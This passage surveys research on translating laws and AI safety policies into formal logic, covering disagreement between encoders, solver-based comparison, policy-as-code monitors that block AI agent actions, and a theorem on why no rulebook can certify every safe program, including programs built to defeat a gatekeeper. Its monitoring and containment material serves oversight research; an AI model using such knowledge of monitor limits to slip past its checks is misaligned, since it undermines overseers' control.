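Some differences between the published encodings could change a verdict. One section lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use of a work is fair. Two coders wrote these as obligations. The third wrote them as plain statements, so under that encoding a decision-maker could ignore one of them without breaching any rule. Only one of the three encodings, as printed, includes the matter of how substantial the copied part was.

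Two coders also handled an exception differently. A right over the commercial rental of sound recordings applies to literary works "other than a computer program". One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the right. Another wrote a general rule and an exception for computer programs that overrides it. Witt and colleagues treat both encodings as technically sound. But in the logic as they define it, a rule applies only when all its conditions have been established. If the record doesn't establish whether a work is a computer program, the right applies under the second encoding but not under the first. The coders had in effect chosen between strong and default negation, and a comparison limited to complete records would not have revealed the difference.

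The coders put an asterisk in the description of open-textured terms such as "sufficient acknowledgment", sometimes adding a note that later readers should consult the case law.

### Supervised and unsupervised encoders

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tried a stricter procedure on mostly the same sections. Eight law students in Dhaka formed two groups of four. The procedure was to build each term from grammatical parts such as subject, predicate and object, then identify duties and permissions, and only then write rules. The researchers compared the groups' encodings twice, first by wording and then after matching by hand the items that meant the same thing.

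| Agreement between the two groups | Rules, by wording | Rules, by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| After training, with researchers monitoring | 86.7% | 97.33% |
| Working independently on other sections | 18.05% | 37.5% |

The procedure may well help coders agree. On the exceptions to infringement, none of the three Australian coders' rules had matched in wording, although those coders had more experience and were native English speakers. But agreement was highest when the work was being monitored by the researchers, who may have passed on their own reading of the Act along with the method. Similarly, a company's staff who learn to encode a safety policy from one supervisor might agree almost perfectly, while an outside auditor who had only the text would encode it differently.

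A second, independent encoding is worth having and need not take long. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) repeats an anecdotal estimate that an experienced coder can encode four or five pages a day. At that rate, a twenty-page framework would take about a week. *Explainability by design* (Buriola, 2025) measures the effort people needed to encode several texts and describes a coding method that includes scenarios for testing the result. If two encoders ran their rules on the same scenarios, an auditor could compare the encodings by counting conflicting verdicts instead of matching their wording.

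### Finding every case on which two encodings disagree

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) uses a solver to find those cases. It illustrates the method with an invented rule about personal data. An organisation may keep data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. It must delete data "if (a) the retention period has expired; (b) the person has requested erasure", with neither "and" nor "or" between the two grounds.

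Let b stand for the legal basis, p for the expired period and e for the request. One encoder takes either ground as sufficient for deletion, and the other requires both. The organisation may then keep the data when

$$f_A = b \land \neg(p \lor e) \qquad \text{or} \qquad f_B = b \land \neg(p \land e)$$

"p or e" and "p and e" give different results exactly when one of the two holds and the other does not. The encodings therefore disagree when

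$$f_A \oplus f_B = b \land (p \oplus e)$$

where $\oplus$ means that exactly one side is true. This leaves two cases. In one, a hospital has a legal basis for keeping a patient's records, the retention period expired last month, and the patient has not asked for erasure. The first encoding requires the hospital to delete the records, and the second lets it keep them.

Real provisions have too many conditions to check by hand, so a SAT solver does the search:

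1. It looks for any combination of true and false conditions on which the two encodings disagree.
2. It drops every condition that is not needed to force the disagreement.
3. It records what remains as an "edge case", excludes everything that case covers, and repeats until it proves that no disagreement is left.

The comparison works only if both encodings use the same terms, and independent encoders rarely do. Vernie and Grabmair therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 group the parts of different encodings that express the same legal concept. The solver then compares each pair of encodings at the most detailed level they share. If one encoder splits "request for erasure" into two ways of making a request and the other does not, the solver treats the request as a single condition.

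### Similar structure, different verdicts

Vernie and Grabmair had nine language models each encode ten provisions of EU law, including articles of the data protection regulation, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act. This gave 90 encodings and 360 pairs of encodings of the same provision. They set aside 56 pairs that shared too little structure to compare meaningfully. In roughly half of the remaining 304 pairs, the two encodings gave the same verdict in every case the solver could construct. The other pairs disagreed on anywhere from one to tens of thousands of edge cases.

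Pairs with more shared structure did not have noticeably fewer edge cases (rank correlation +0.09, where 0 means no relationship). Even in the quarter of pairs with the most overlap, only 42% were equivalent. In the retention example, the two encodings have nearly the same parts in the same arrangement, but one has "or" where the other has "and". An auditor who finds two encodings alike has therefore learned little about whether they agree. The copyright percentages have the same weakness, because overlap in wording need not indicate agreement on verdicts either.

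Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the other models in 71% of its pairs and Qwen 3.5 in 32%, but Vernie and Grabmair warn against treating these rates as a ranking. A model can differ from the rest because it was the only one to interpret the provision correctly.

The most striking disagreement concerns Article 5 of the AI Act, whose prohibited practices include using biometric data to categorise individuals by race, political opinion and other sensitive traits. The prohibition does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets", or, in the words that follow, "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". A language model turned the solver's result into a story about a company that sells police forces a system that infers race from faces but does not label or filter lawfully acquired datasets.

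The encodings by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 made the system a prohibited practice, while those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 did not. DeepSeek-V3.2's encoding did not contain the relevant choice. The first four encodings applied the law enforcement exception only if the data had been lawfully acquired, whereas the other four treated law enforcement as an exception in its own right. People also disagree about how to read this sentence. According to Vernie and Grabmair, the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one application of a single exception, and civil-society groups defend a narrower reading.

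Readers who agree about the facts disagree about how two conditions combine, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The solver can turn such a question into a short case for the text's author to answer before the situation arises, but it cannot decide the question itself.

Other disagreements are plain mistakes. Under an EU directive, a contract term can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. A term counts as not negotiated if the seller drafted it in advance and the consumer therefore could not influence it. A seller who claims that a standard term was negotiated must prove it. Kimi K2.5's formalisation treated a term as not negotiated only if the seller had both drafted it in advance and failed to prove negotiation, whereas those of two other models accepted either condition. Vernie and Grabmair agree with the other two. The solver's output looks the same for a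 mistake and a true ambiguity, so someone who knows the law has to distinguish them.

Encoding errors can also directly affect what is permitted. In the study by Horner and colleagues, language models translated an Australian telecommunications code. One encoding listed four situations in which a supplier may close a customer's complaint but omitted the rule that the supplier must otherwise keep it open. A reader who treats whatever isn't forbidden as allowed would conclude that the supplier could close any complaint.

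### What the solver cannot compare

The main weakness of Vernie and Grabmair's method is that a language model decides which concepts match. The solver may report a false disagreement if the model wrongly pairs two conditions, or miss a real one if the model fails to pair conditions that belong together. Vernie and Grabmair chose Claude Opus 4.6 because it gave the most consistent groupings over five runs on three provisions, but consistency doesn't show that the groupings are correct. They inspected its matches and found them mostly accurate, with some omissions, but did not have experts check them systematically. The same model wrote one of the nine encodings and all the scenarios. Nobody separately tested whether the scenarios fit the solver's cases, and the police scenario includes a medical purpose that does not appear in the prohibition on biometric categorisation.

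The solver cannot detect a mistake that all the encoders made. In the contract example, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 disagreed about one point, but both treated advance drafting as part of the definition of a non-negotiated term. The directive gives it only as one case in which a term always counts as not negotiated. Two auditors may likewise both be wrong even if their encodings agree everywhere.

The comparison also does not cover missing facts, because each condition in these encodings is either true or false. It would therefore not show the choice on which the copyright coders disagreed over computer programs, or distinguish two readings of the Codex rule that differ only when a fact is missing.

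It is also hard to know how much of the disagreement comes from the law. Each model received one article without the recitals, guidelines or court decisions that a lawyer would consult, and its instructions were to draw on its knowledge of EU law and not merely restate the text. Each model also wrote only one encoding per provision, so the study cannot separate differences between models from variation between attempts by the same model. Horner and colleagues found that a model's output could change even when they fixed the settings meant to make it repeatable. The even split over Article 5 might have been five to three in another run, but that result would still have exposed the ambiguous sentence.

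### One election, several sets of deputies

A solver lists cases that could arise but doesn't show whether they ever will. In *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, Coppola (2026) measured the effect that competing readings of a law would have had in an actual case, the Italian general election of September 2022.

Italy fills 245 of the 400 seats in its Chamber of Deputies from party lists in 27 constituencies. The law first fixes how many of these seats each coalition or independent party wins nationally, then distributes them among the constituencies. Within a constituency, leftover seats go to the coalitions or parties with the largest remainders, excluding any that have already reached their national total. Suppose a party is owed one more seat and has the largest remainder in both the north and the south. Its northern candidate is elected if officials start in the north, and its southern candidate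 if they start in the south, because the party is excluded once it receives that seat. The law does not specify how officials should interleave these steps.

An earlier analysis by Crafa had identified three algorithms that fit the text. Coppola ran all three on the votes of 2022:

- The first handles the constituencies in sequence. Reversing their order replaced six deputies with six others, and 1,000 random orders produced 560 different outcomes. In 29% of those orders, one or two seats were left that no rule in the text could fill.
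- The second left two seats unfilled when run in the order that the national electoral office uses in its worksheets.
- The third is the one officials apply. Its result does not depend on the order unless there is a tie.

In the office's order, four deputies under the first reading are replaced by four others under the third. The parties' national totals are the same under both readings, but in 9% of the random orders those totals also differed.

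Coppola could also check his program against an official result. The version based on actual practice matched 389 of the 391 seats it modelled by name, and the other two were among four seats that a parliamentary committee had placed under investigation. The comparison could expose a misreading of a single sentence. It also showed where official practice had settled how to read the text. For example, the law calls for summing the votes of "all the lists" at one step, but the official worksheets include only lists that qualified for seats.

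None of this settles which reading is legally correct. Coppola calls the three algorithms admissible only in the sense that they follow the wording, and a court might reject a reading that can leave seats empty. But no word in the provision is obscure, so a coder who marked vague terms with asterisks would have marked nothing. Someone who wrote the procedure in an ordinary programming language would have had to process the constituencies in some order, and might have settled the question without noticing it. An encoder who left the order open in answer set programming would have seen many answer sets.

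### Grading a reading against what people did

Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, objects to grading an encoding of a law against answers written by someone who read the same law, because an encoding that shares that person's mistakes can still score well. Bae instead graded encodings against 10,901 annual disclosures in which listed Korean companies stated whether they were small or medium enterprises.

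Korea changed its size tests in 2015. A transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old tests keep their status until the end of March 2018. Without this provision, Bae's encoding agreed with 83–86% of the disclosures; once he added it, agreement rose to 89–90%. The provision is in the addenda to an amendment, so two people who encoded only the main text would both have missed it, and comparing their encodings would not have revealed the omission.

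Readers disagree about what happened to these companies in April 2018. On one reading, those still above the new limits received a further three-year grace period. On the other, which Bae adopted, they lost their status at once. The two readings give different results for 189 disclosures, and 130 of these fit Bae's. Self-interest probably does not explain those 130, since they treat a valuable status as lost. But the other 59 fit the first reading, so companies appear to have interpreted the same provision differently when applying it to themselves. The disclosures show what companies did, and Bae does not claim that they settle what the law required.

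Four language models also wrote rules for the same decisions. Giving a model the right provisions seemed to help more when Bae graded the rules against his own encoding than when he graded them against the disclosures. He considers this analysis exploratory and notes that the gap arises partly by construction. Still, a company that tests an automated encoding of its safety policy only against its own staff's interpretation could overestimate the encoding's quality in the same way.

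Such records would be hard to find for AI policies. A developer's past release decisions show how it reads its own framework, but in the Codex dispute, OpenAI's reading was what its critics contested. Auditors would also need to know which version applies if a company revises its framework between evaluating a model and releasing it. This may be stated in a transitional note or not stated anywhere.

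Records can also show how people apply an open-textured term over time. Bae's comparison case was German hospitals that fell below the minimum number of procedures required for certain treatments. Whether such a hospital may continue depends partly on whether insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Over four years, the share of below-threshold sites allowed to continue rose from 34% to 64%. The insurers may have changed their standard, or the hospitals may have changed. An encoding of the rule could only record each insurer's judgement as a fact.

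### Encodings that lawyers can read

Someone with authority over the text can correct a wrong encoding only if they understand the encoding. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language in which each passage of code corresponds to a paragraph of the law. The language uses a form of default logic with priorities, in which a general rule holds unless an exception or a higher-ranking rule applies. This suits statutes that give the general case first and the exceptions later. For example, a US tax provision exempts up to $250,000 of the profit from selling a home, and a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples.

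Merigoux and colleagues designed the language with lawyers, who confirmed that its long keywords made the code easier to read. Their evaluation also included user studies. While encoding French family benefits, they found a bug in the government's implementation. Readability matters in the case of the release policy, where two encoders each added a different priority without noticing. The policy's author could read either encoding beside the text and object that no sentence contains the added priority.

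Reading studies do not measure agreement between encoders, because a lawyer who can follow an encoding might still have written a different one. Catala requires programmers to make some choices explicit, such as how to count "two years" in a statute. But two programmers can choose differently, and a lawyer reading either version might accept it.

### How well laws stand in for safety policies

AI safety policies share the features of statutes that led these encoders to disagree. Both contain exceptions, lists, cross-references and terms that need judgement, and people who did not draft them have to apply them. Article 5 is a rule about AI systems, and a company could put a similar prohibition in its usage policy. The same kinds of disagreement should therefore arise with safety policies, though the percentages may differ.

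Some differences between these texts and safety policies suggest that people would disagree more about the policies. Copyright coders can consult decades of court decisions, and language models have probably learned from commentary on EU law during training, but a new safety framework has no court decisions or commentary to draw on. Catala's designers limit it to areas such as taxes and benefits, where the law defines its categories well and rarely calls for judgement. A threshold such as "significant uplift" is much more like the German insurers' "justified substantial doubts" than like a tax bracket.

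However, Vernie and Grabmair deliberately chose complex provisions with several interacting conditions, so a short release rule might produce fewer conflicts. A company can also ask the people who wrote the policy what they meant, and can amend a sentence without going through parliament. If someone had raised the Codex case while OpenAI was drafting its framework, OpenAI could have added a sentence saying whether the safeguards applied.

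## Tests of whether a formal policy matches its text

Comparing encodings with each other misses any mistake they share, so someone also has to compare an encoding with the text. A solver can compute an encoding's verdicts from its formulas, but it cannot by itself check them against the text, because nobody has written down the verdicts that the text's author intended. If an expert wrote them down, the result would be a second encoding. The solver could then prove that the two encodings always agree, but the expert would still have to show that the second is faithful to the text.

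Proofs about an encoding can succeed even when the encoding is badly wrong. In one test in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) reversed a rule requiring a dialysis machine to disconnect and sound an alarm when its fluid falls below 33°C. The solver found the reversed rule consistent with all the machine's other requirements.

Enforcement can't correct a faulty policy either. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks each action of an AI agent against rules in Datalog, a simpler relative of answer set programming. They guarantee that the monitor blocks every action the rules deny, provided that it intercepts every relevant action and receives correct facts. But they state that this guarantee is only as good as the policy. The monitor lets an unsafe action through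 if the rules permit it, and it can't supply a condition that the translator left out.

### Checking each requirement and each rule

Palumbo and colleagues apply two checks when a language model has translated a policy into Datalog. Coverage asks whether every requirement in the text has at least one rule. Faithfulness, in a narrower sense than for a whole encoding, asks whether every rule has a basis in the requirements it claims to encode. In their example, the policy forbids an agent to send a message outside the organisation if untrusted input has influenced the message and it contains sensitive data. Written in the notation of the earlier examples, the rule is

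`deny(A) :- external_send(A), tainted(A), has_secret(A).`

The coverage check fails if the translator omits this rule, and the faithfulness check fails if the translator adds a rule with no source in the text, such as a ban on sending messages at weekends. A subtler error is to drop the condition "tainted(A)", so that the rule blocks every external message with sensitive data. A reviewer who only matches requirements to rules would miss this, because the requirement still has a rule and the rule still has a source. To catch the error, the reviewer has to compare the conditions one by one.

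Even a rule that includes all its conditions can depend on a doubtful definition. This system treats everything a language model writes as depending on every message in the history it received. An email is therefore "tainted" if that history included an untrusted document, even if the document didn't affect the email. This is a cautious reading of "influenced" that the English sentence doesn't require. Palumbo and colleagues point out that when a check fails, the cause may be a translation error or an ambiguity in the source, and that someone has to revise the rules in either case.

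Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automate much of this review. All three work for Sondera, which publishes software for enforcing such policies. A language model translates an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar, a language for access rules that Amazon Web Services released. Two critics then check the result. The first uses Cedar's own tools to find syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never apply. Only the second, another language model, checks whether the rules match the text, and its judgement carries no formal guarantee.

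Mondl and colleagues tried the method on an 88-rule policy for an agent that works with patient records. Another team had drafted the policy with a language model's help and hand-coded 23 of its rules. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the agent and counted how many their Cedar rules would have blocked. The most informative runs are those in which the hand-coded rules were active and the agent broke none of them. The Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of 300 such runs on ordinary tasks and 42 of 49 on tasks meant to provoke violations.

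The paper concludes that its translation covers more of the policy than the hand-coded rules do. The block rate is weak evidence for this, because it also rises if an encoding is too strict. On ordinary tasks, Cedar blocked 94–100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. The two policy rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain the user's confirmation before writing. The agent may have skipped these steps, or the encoding may have failed to recognise a confirmation. Someone would have to compare the blocked runs with the policy to find out which.

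They label each rule with its source, which makes such a review easier. Of the 29 rules that blocked something, 15 cite the policy and 14 cite the other team's code, from which a language model had transcribed extra restrictions to make the comparison fair. The labels also help a reviewer see which parts of the policy the rules cover. Four of its eight sections have no Cedar rules, since they concern matters such as how the agent presents itself, which would require judging its prose. A label only identifies the source, so the reviewer must still compare the rule with it. For example, one rule blocks requests for more than 50 results to enforce a requirement that queries be narrow, and the code comments describe it as a heuristic. Someone with authority over the policy would have to decide whether a limit of 50 is narrow enough.

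### Requirements for a haemodialysis machine

Hall and Eiers tried a wider range of checks on 64 published safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requirements into formulas over a fixed vocabulary of 85 variables, such as whether an alarm is active or how fast blood is flowing. An SMT solver, which resembles a SAT solver but also handles numbers, then checked whether all the requirements can hold together, whether the condition of each one can ever occur, whether each one can be broken, and whether any of them already follows from the others.

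The solver found nothing wrong on the first three questions, but reported two requirements as redundant. One of them makes the machine bypass its filter when the conductivity of the dialysis fluid leaves the permitted range. Another requirement is that the conductivity stay between 12.5 and 16.0 millisiemens per centimetre. In the model, the machine always meets every requirement, so the conductivity never leaves this range and the bypass rule never has any effect.

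This evidence does not justify deleting the bypass rule. The rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which specifies what the machine must do when the conductivity is out of range. The encoding states the duty to keep the conductivity in range as a fact, so the rule appears redundant. Hall and Eiers therefore treat redundancy as a reason for a person to review the rule. A safety framework could produce the same result if one clause requires model weights to stay secure and another specifies what to do after a theft.

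They also tested the translation itself, with these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Translate the formulas into English and back, and compare | 64 of 64 equivalent |
| The same for 144 requirements of a pain-relief pump | 135 equivalent at first, all 144 after one repair |
| Alter requirements in ways modelled on reported machine faults | 249 of 256 changes detected |
| Alter the English by hand, translate it afresh, and compare | 63 of 64 changes detected |
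| Encode each requirement five times and compare | 12 of 64 had conflicting encodings |

The first two rows report round-trip tests, which catch content that the translation loses or garbles. On the pain-relief pump, for example, the test exposed missing "else" branches and mixed-up alarm codes. But it can miss a misreading of the original text. Suppose an encoder takes the "and" in the Codex rule to require both properties of one model. When the formula is translated back into English, the safeguards will apply to a model with "both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy". This sentence is clearer than the original, so translating it again gives the same formula, and the check passes.

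A person comparing the reconstructed sentence with the original might notice the added "both". Hall and Eiers compared the two versions with an automatic similarity measure, which averaged 96.2%, but such a score may barely change when an "or" becomes an "and".

Altering the requirements tests whether the method can detect a change that matters. For the fourth row, Hall and Eiers gave each requirement a plausible defect, such as a different threshold or the wrong action. None of the 64 defects made the requirements contradict each other, so a consistency check would have missed them all. Comparing each new formula with the original caught all but one. In the remaining case, the 85 variables could not express the difference between the original and altered sentences, a problem that no choice of rules can fix.

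A high detection rate does not show that the original formulas were right. It may not even show that the translator responds to meaning, since a translator that produced a different formula on every attempt would also appear to detect every change. So the test needs unaltered requirements as a control. The round trip partly provides this, because requirements that were reworded without changing their meaning produced equivalent formulas.

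### Encoding one requirement several times

The last row of the table comes from a test for ambiguity. Hall and Eiers had the same model encode each requirement five times, with settings adjusted to encourage variety, and used the solver to look for a situation in which two encodings differed. One pair of requirements set a limit on air bubbles for blood flows of "0 to 200" millilitres per minute and another for "200 to 400". The encodings disagreed at exactly 200.

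The model then received such cases and rewrote the requirement until five new encodings agreed. All 12 flagged requirements reached agreement, but one lost part of its content. The original required the machine to deliver an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume", while the rewritten version says "at exactly the set rate" and omits the option of a set volume. Agreement among the model's encodings of its own rewritten sentence therefore doesn't show that the sentence means what the original did. Hall and Eiers pass the rewritten text to a user for approval, and that user would have to notice the missing option.

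Their count of 12 is also uncertain. The paper lists 14 different encodings for the anticoagulant requirement, but five attempts can produce at most five. It also reports that only 44% of all pairs of encodings agreed, but if 52 of the 64 requirements always gave the same encoding, more than 80% of pairs should have agreed.

Unanimous encodings do not prove that a text is clear either, since a model may produce the most common reading every time. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that their tests do not directly measure faithfulness and that a translation could pass some of them while missing part of the meaning. For instance, their formulas describe only the machine's current state, so they can only approximate a requirement that the blood pump stop and stay stopped.

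Errors in the encoding also affect any result that uses the encoding as the standard. In another experiment, a language model answered 65 questions about what the machine must do, and the solver rejected answers that did not follow from the formulas. When the model also received a concrete counterexample for each rejected answer, its final accuracy was 98.5%, compared with 55.4% without feedback. Answers were scored as accurate if they followed from the formulas, so if a requirement had been misread during encoding, the feedback would lead the model to a wrong answer that would be scored as correct.

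### Asking an expert about cases

Some of these gaps close if a person judges what the encoding does in concrete cases. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe a commercial service from Amazon Web Services that checks chatbot answers against a company's policy. Language models first translate the policy into formulas, and the company's experts can then vet the result in three ways:

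- A linter, a program that scans for common defects, reports unused terms and contradictory rules.
- The experts read the rules in English sentences that fixed templates produce, so that no language model can introduce an error at this stage.
- The experts test the rules on cases, including ones that the solver constructs, and compare each result with the one they expect.

Reading every rule gives strong assurance but takes a long time, and the service produced 1,467 rules from one 274-page document. Test cases require less reading and, unlike the round trip and the consistency check, compare the formal policy's verdict with the intended one. They show a match only for the cases that someone tries, though a solver can help by finding cases near the boundary of a rule.

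A second safeguard checks the chatbot's answers, not the policy. Three language models translate each answer separately, and by default the service approves the answer only if all three translations agree in meaning and the answer follows from the policy. All three models use the same encoding of the policy, so a clause misread in that encoding affects them equally.

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, three times each, without expert vetting. They report 99.4% "soundness", meaning that 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. A service that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure, and theirs approved 14.9% of the answers it should have approved. Of its 179 approvals, 10 (nearly 6%) were wrong. They argue that their customers mainly want to know how often a given request leads to a wrong approval, and that a chatbot can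 revise a rejected answer or pass it to a person. This is reasonable for customer service, but an auditor who wants to rely on an approval needs to know the 6% error rate among approvals.

A small case study of Ryanair's refund policy used 62 test items. Vetting raised the number of correct approvals from 11 to 20, out of a possible 44, and eliminated both wrong approvals. The vetting took several hours. Only about a third of the test items were kept out of it, so the gain on new questions might be smaller.

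The experts had to settle some questions that the text left open. For example, one sentence offers a refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't say whether a passenger who flew anyway can claim it. The translation introduced other problems. The policy begins by stating "If your flight operated and you didn't travel, you're not entitled to a refund", and a later section lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The translation made both the opening rule and the exceptions strict, so it treated a passenger who was refused boarding and whose flight had left as a logical impossibility. That result led the experts to the error.

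### When "only" applies to one section

Rules that apply more widely than their writers intended are common in at least one kind of policy, access-control policies, which determine who may do what with an organisation's data. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) examined five public policies of this kind, each of which exists both as an English description and as formal rules. Their paper is about systems in which a machine learning model decides some requests and a fixed list of prohibitions overrides it. A person writes this list from the English description. Engineers can verify the software that enforces the list, but this does not show that the list is right.

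Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati call a prohibition sound if it blocks nothing that the formal rules grant, so that no request $x$ satisfies

$$\text{prohibited}(x) \land \text{granted}(x).$$

The tests covered every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy. Sampling would have been much less reliable. If a prohibition wrongly blocks 400 of 600,000 possible requests, a random sample of 1,000 misses all 400 about half the time.

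One author wrote the prohibitions from the English description, with the formal rules removed, and finalized them before testing. The study separates two kinds of source sentence. "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices" states a restriction, so a prohibition on everyone else directly transcribes it. "The author of an item can read it" only gives a permission, so someone who encodes it as a ban on all other readers has made a mistake, whatever the formal rules say. Pooling the two kinds would attribute the encoder's errors to the policy's structure. Sorting the sentences mechanically, by whether they contain "only", "except" or "unless", gave the same division as sorting them by hand.

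Three Claude models then repeated the task without seeing the formal rules, the results or each other's work. The second column below covers only prohibitions based on explicit restrictions. For the two policies that contain explicit restrictions, the last two columns show the damage if an organisation had enforced each encoder's complete list without checking it.

| Encoder | Unsound prohibitions | Legitimate requests blocked, E-Document policy | Legitimate requests blocked, Workforce policy |
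|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 16 of 23 | 51.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 | 15.9% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 | 26.5% | 59.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 | 70.2% | 78.0% |

The three models wrote 109 prohibitions, of which 63 were unsound. For 15 sentences, at least two encoders wrote a prohibition and all of those prohibitions were unsound. Comparing the encoders with each other would not have revealed these errors.

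The invoice sentence shows the cause. It is Rule 7 of the E-Document policy and belongs to one subsection of the rules for a large bank. Rule 12, elsewhere in the bank's rules, lets auditors read invoices. A prohibition transcribed from Rule 7 blocks the auditors, because they are not in the sales department. In general, the policy grants a request if at least one of its rules does:

$$\text{granted}(x) = g_1(x) \lor g_2(x) \lor \dots \lor g_n(x).$$

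The word "only" in the sentence for rule $i$ excludes other people within that rule's subsection. The encoder instead applies it to the whole policy, so it prohibits the action whenever $g_i$ fails, even if another $g_j$ grants it.

The wrongly blocked requests fit this explanation. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati traced 137,454 of them to the rules that grant them, counting a request once for each prohibition that blocked it. In 97% of cases, other rules granted the request but the prohibition's source rule did not. In 86% of cases, all the rules that granted it were in other subsections.

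Limiting each prohibition to the organisation named in the section heading fixed only 11 of 79 unsound prohibitions. In the Workforce policy, one company lets only its Provisioning group receive notifications about refilling stock, while another lets only Technician Support receive them. The author applied the first company's rule everywhere, which blocked 20 legitimate requests at the second company. The three models limited the rule to the first company, and their prohibitions were sound. This repair can't help with the invoices, because the auditors and the sales staff work for the same bank and the formal vocabulary has no term for a subsection.

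Twelve of the models' 113 prohibitions failed in the opposite way and blocked nothing. For example, one sentence restricts "Registered Private Receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the data are unregistered. A prohibition that blocks nothing passes the soundness check automatically, so the study also counts how many requests each prohibition covers.

The percentages describe only two policies, because the other three contain no explicit restrictions. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati do not offer the figures as an estimate for policies in general, and they treat the formal rules as correct. If the bank had wanted only its sales staff to see invoices, Rule 12 would be the mistake, but the solver would report the same conflict.

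AI developers rarely have formal rules to compare with their English text, but an auditor can still use the method by encoding permissions and restrictions separately and searching for actions that are both permitted and restricted. Suppose a framework's section on internal testing allows only the red team to use a model without its safety filters, but in a later section the company promises outside evaluators the same access. The search would flag an outside evaluator's use of the unfiltered model as a conflict, and the company could then clarify whether it meant "only" to exclude outside evaluators.

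### Clear rules that nobody can always apply

A rule can have a single agreed meaning and still leave cases that no procedure can decide. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who must decide from the code whether each one may run. The main theorem applies under these conditions:

- The programs are in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on time or memory.
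- The rule judges a program by its visible behaviour.
- Every verdict needs a finite certificate that a machine can check in finite time.

Take the rule "never open the safe", where opening the safe is one specified operation. Let $B(p,t)$ mean that program $p$ opens the safe within $t$ steps. Then

$$p \text{ is permitted} \iff \forall t\; \neg B(p,t).$$

A violation always has a certificate, namely the number of steps after which the safe opens, since anyone can run the program for that long and see. The proof that compliance has no such system of certificates takes four steps:

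1. For any computation, write a program that carries it out silently and opens the safe only if the computation stops.
2. This program is safe exactly when the computation never stops.
3. Suppose a rulebook had certificates for all safe programs and for no unsafe ones. Searching for a certificate would then eventually confirm, for every computation that never stops, that it never stops.
4. Running a computation eventually confirms that it stops, if it does. Carrying out both searches side by side would determine whether any given computation stops, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this.

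Some such programs are short and easy to read. One checks each even number from four upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is true.

Other kinds of rule are worse in this respect, because no rulebook can certify all the compliant programs and none can certify all the violations. Two examples are the rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret and the rule that every request must eventually receive an answer. A longer rulebook doesn't remove the problem. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for its own safety certificate and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would open the safe and the certificate would be wrong. The program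 therefore never finds a certificate and never opens the safe, so it is a safe program that the rulebook fails to certify. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checking procedure.

A time limit makes the question decidable. To find out whether a program opens the safe within an hour, the gatekeeper can run it in isolation for an hour. No checker that is always right can be much faster on every program, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

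These are worst-case results, and Pérez-Acle says their ingredients are classical. The construction with the safe comes from earlier work on containing AI systems. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, a test of 128 steps caught every program known to be unsafe. The difficulty comes mainly from programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper.

This limit is different from ambiguity. Two people who accept the formula for "never open the safe" read the rule identically, but they cannot always compute whether a program complies. The Codex sentence is ambiguous because its readings, each of which takes only a few lines to apply, lead to different verdicts. Redrafting can remove that ambiguity, but no redrafting that preserves the meaning of "never open the safe" will let a gatekeeper determine whether the Goldbach program complies.

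A solver can always work out the verdicts of a release policy that applies a few rules to a fixed list of facts, so the theorem does not affect such a policy. It matters when a policy requires a developer to show that a program will never do something. The gatekeeper can respond by admitting only programs in a form that is easy to check, such as those whose code does not contain the forbidden operation, although this excludes some safe programs. Pérez-Acle also recommends wording requirements so that a visible event establishes compliance. For example, a finite log can show that a program has met the requirement "The program must publish a signed attestation before acting."

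## Benchmarks of policies compiled to logic

A benchmark tests a whole system, from policy text to verdict, by running it on cases that each have one correct answer and counting how often its verdict matches. Several research groups have built or reused such benchmarks for systems in which a language model interprets the text and formal rules determine the verdict.

### From a policy document to a fee

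Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, describe a system built at IBM that reaches a verdict in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 reads the policy once and writes an answer set program. It also writes a schema, which lists the facts that the program needs about each case.
2. For each query, another language model fills in the schema. This model never sees the policy.
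3. Ordinary code turns the facts into atoms, Clingo computes the answer sets, and more code translates the result into a decision.

For a question about baggage fees, the second model extracts the cabin class, the route, and the size and weight of each bag, and Clingo calculates the price. Only the extraction can vary from run to run.

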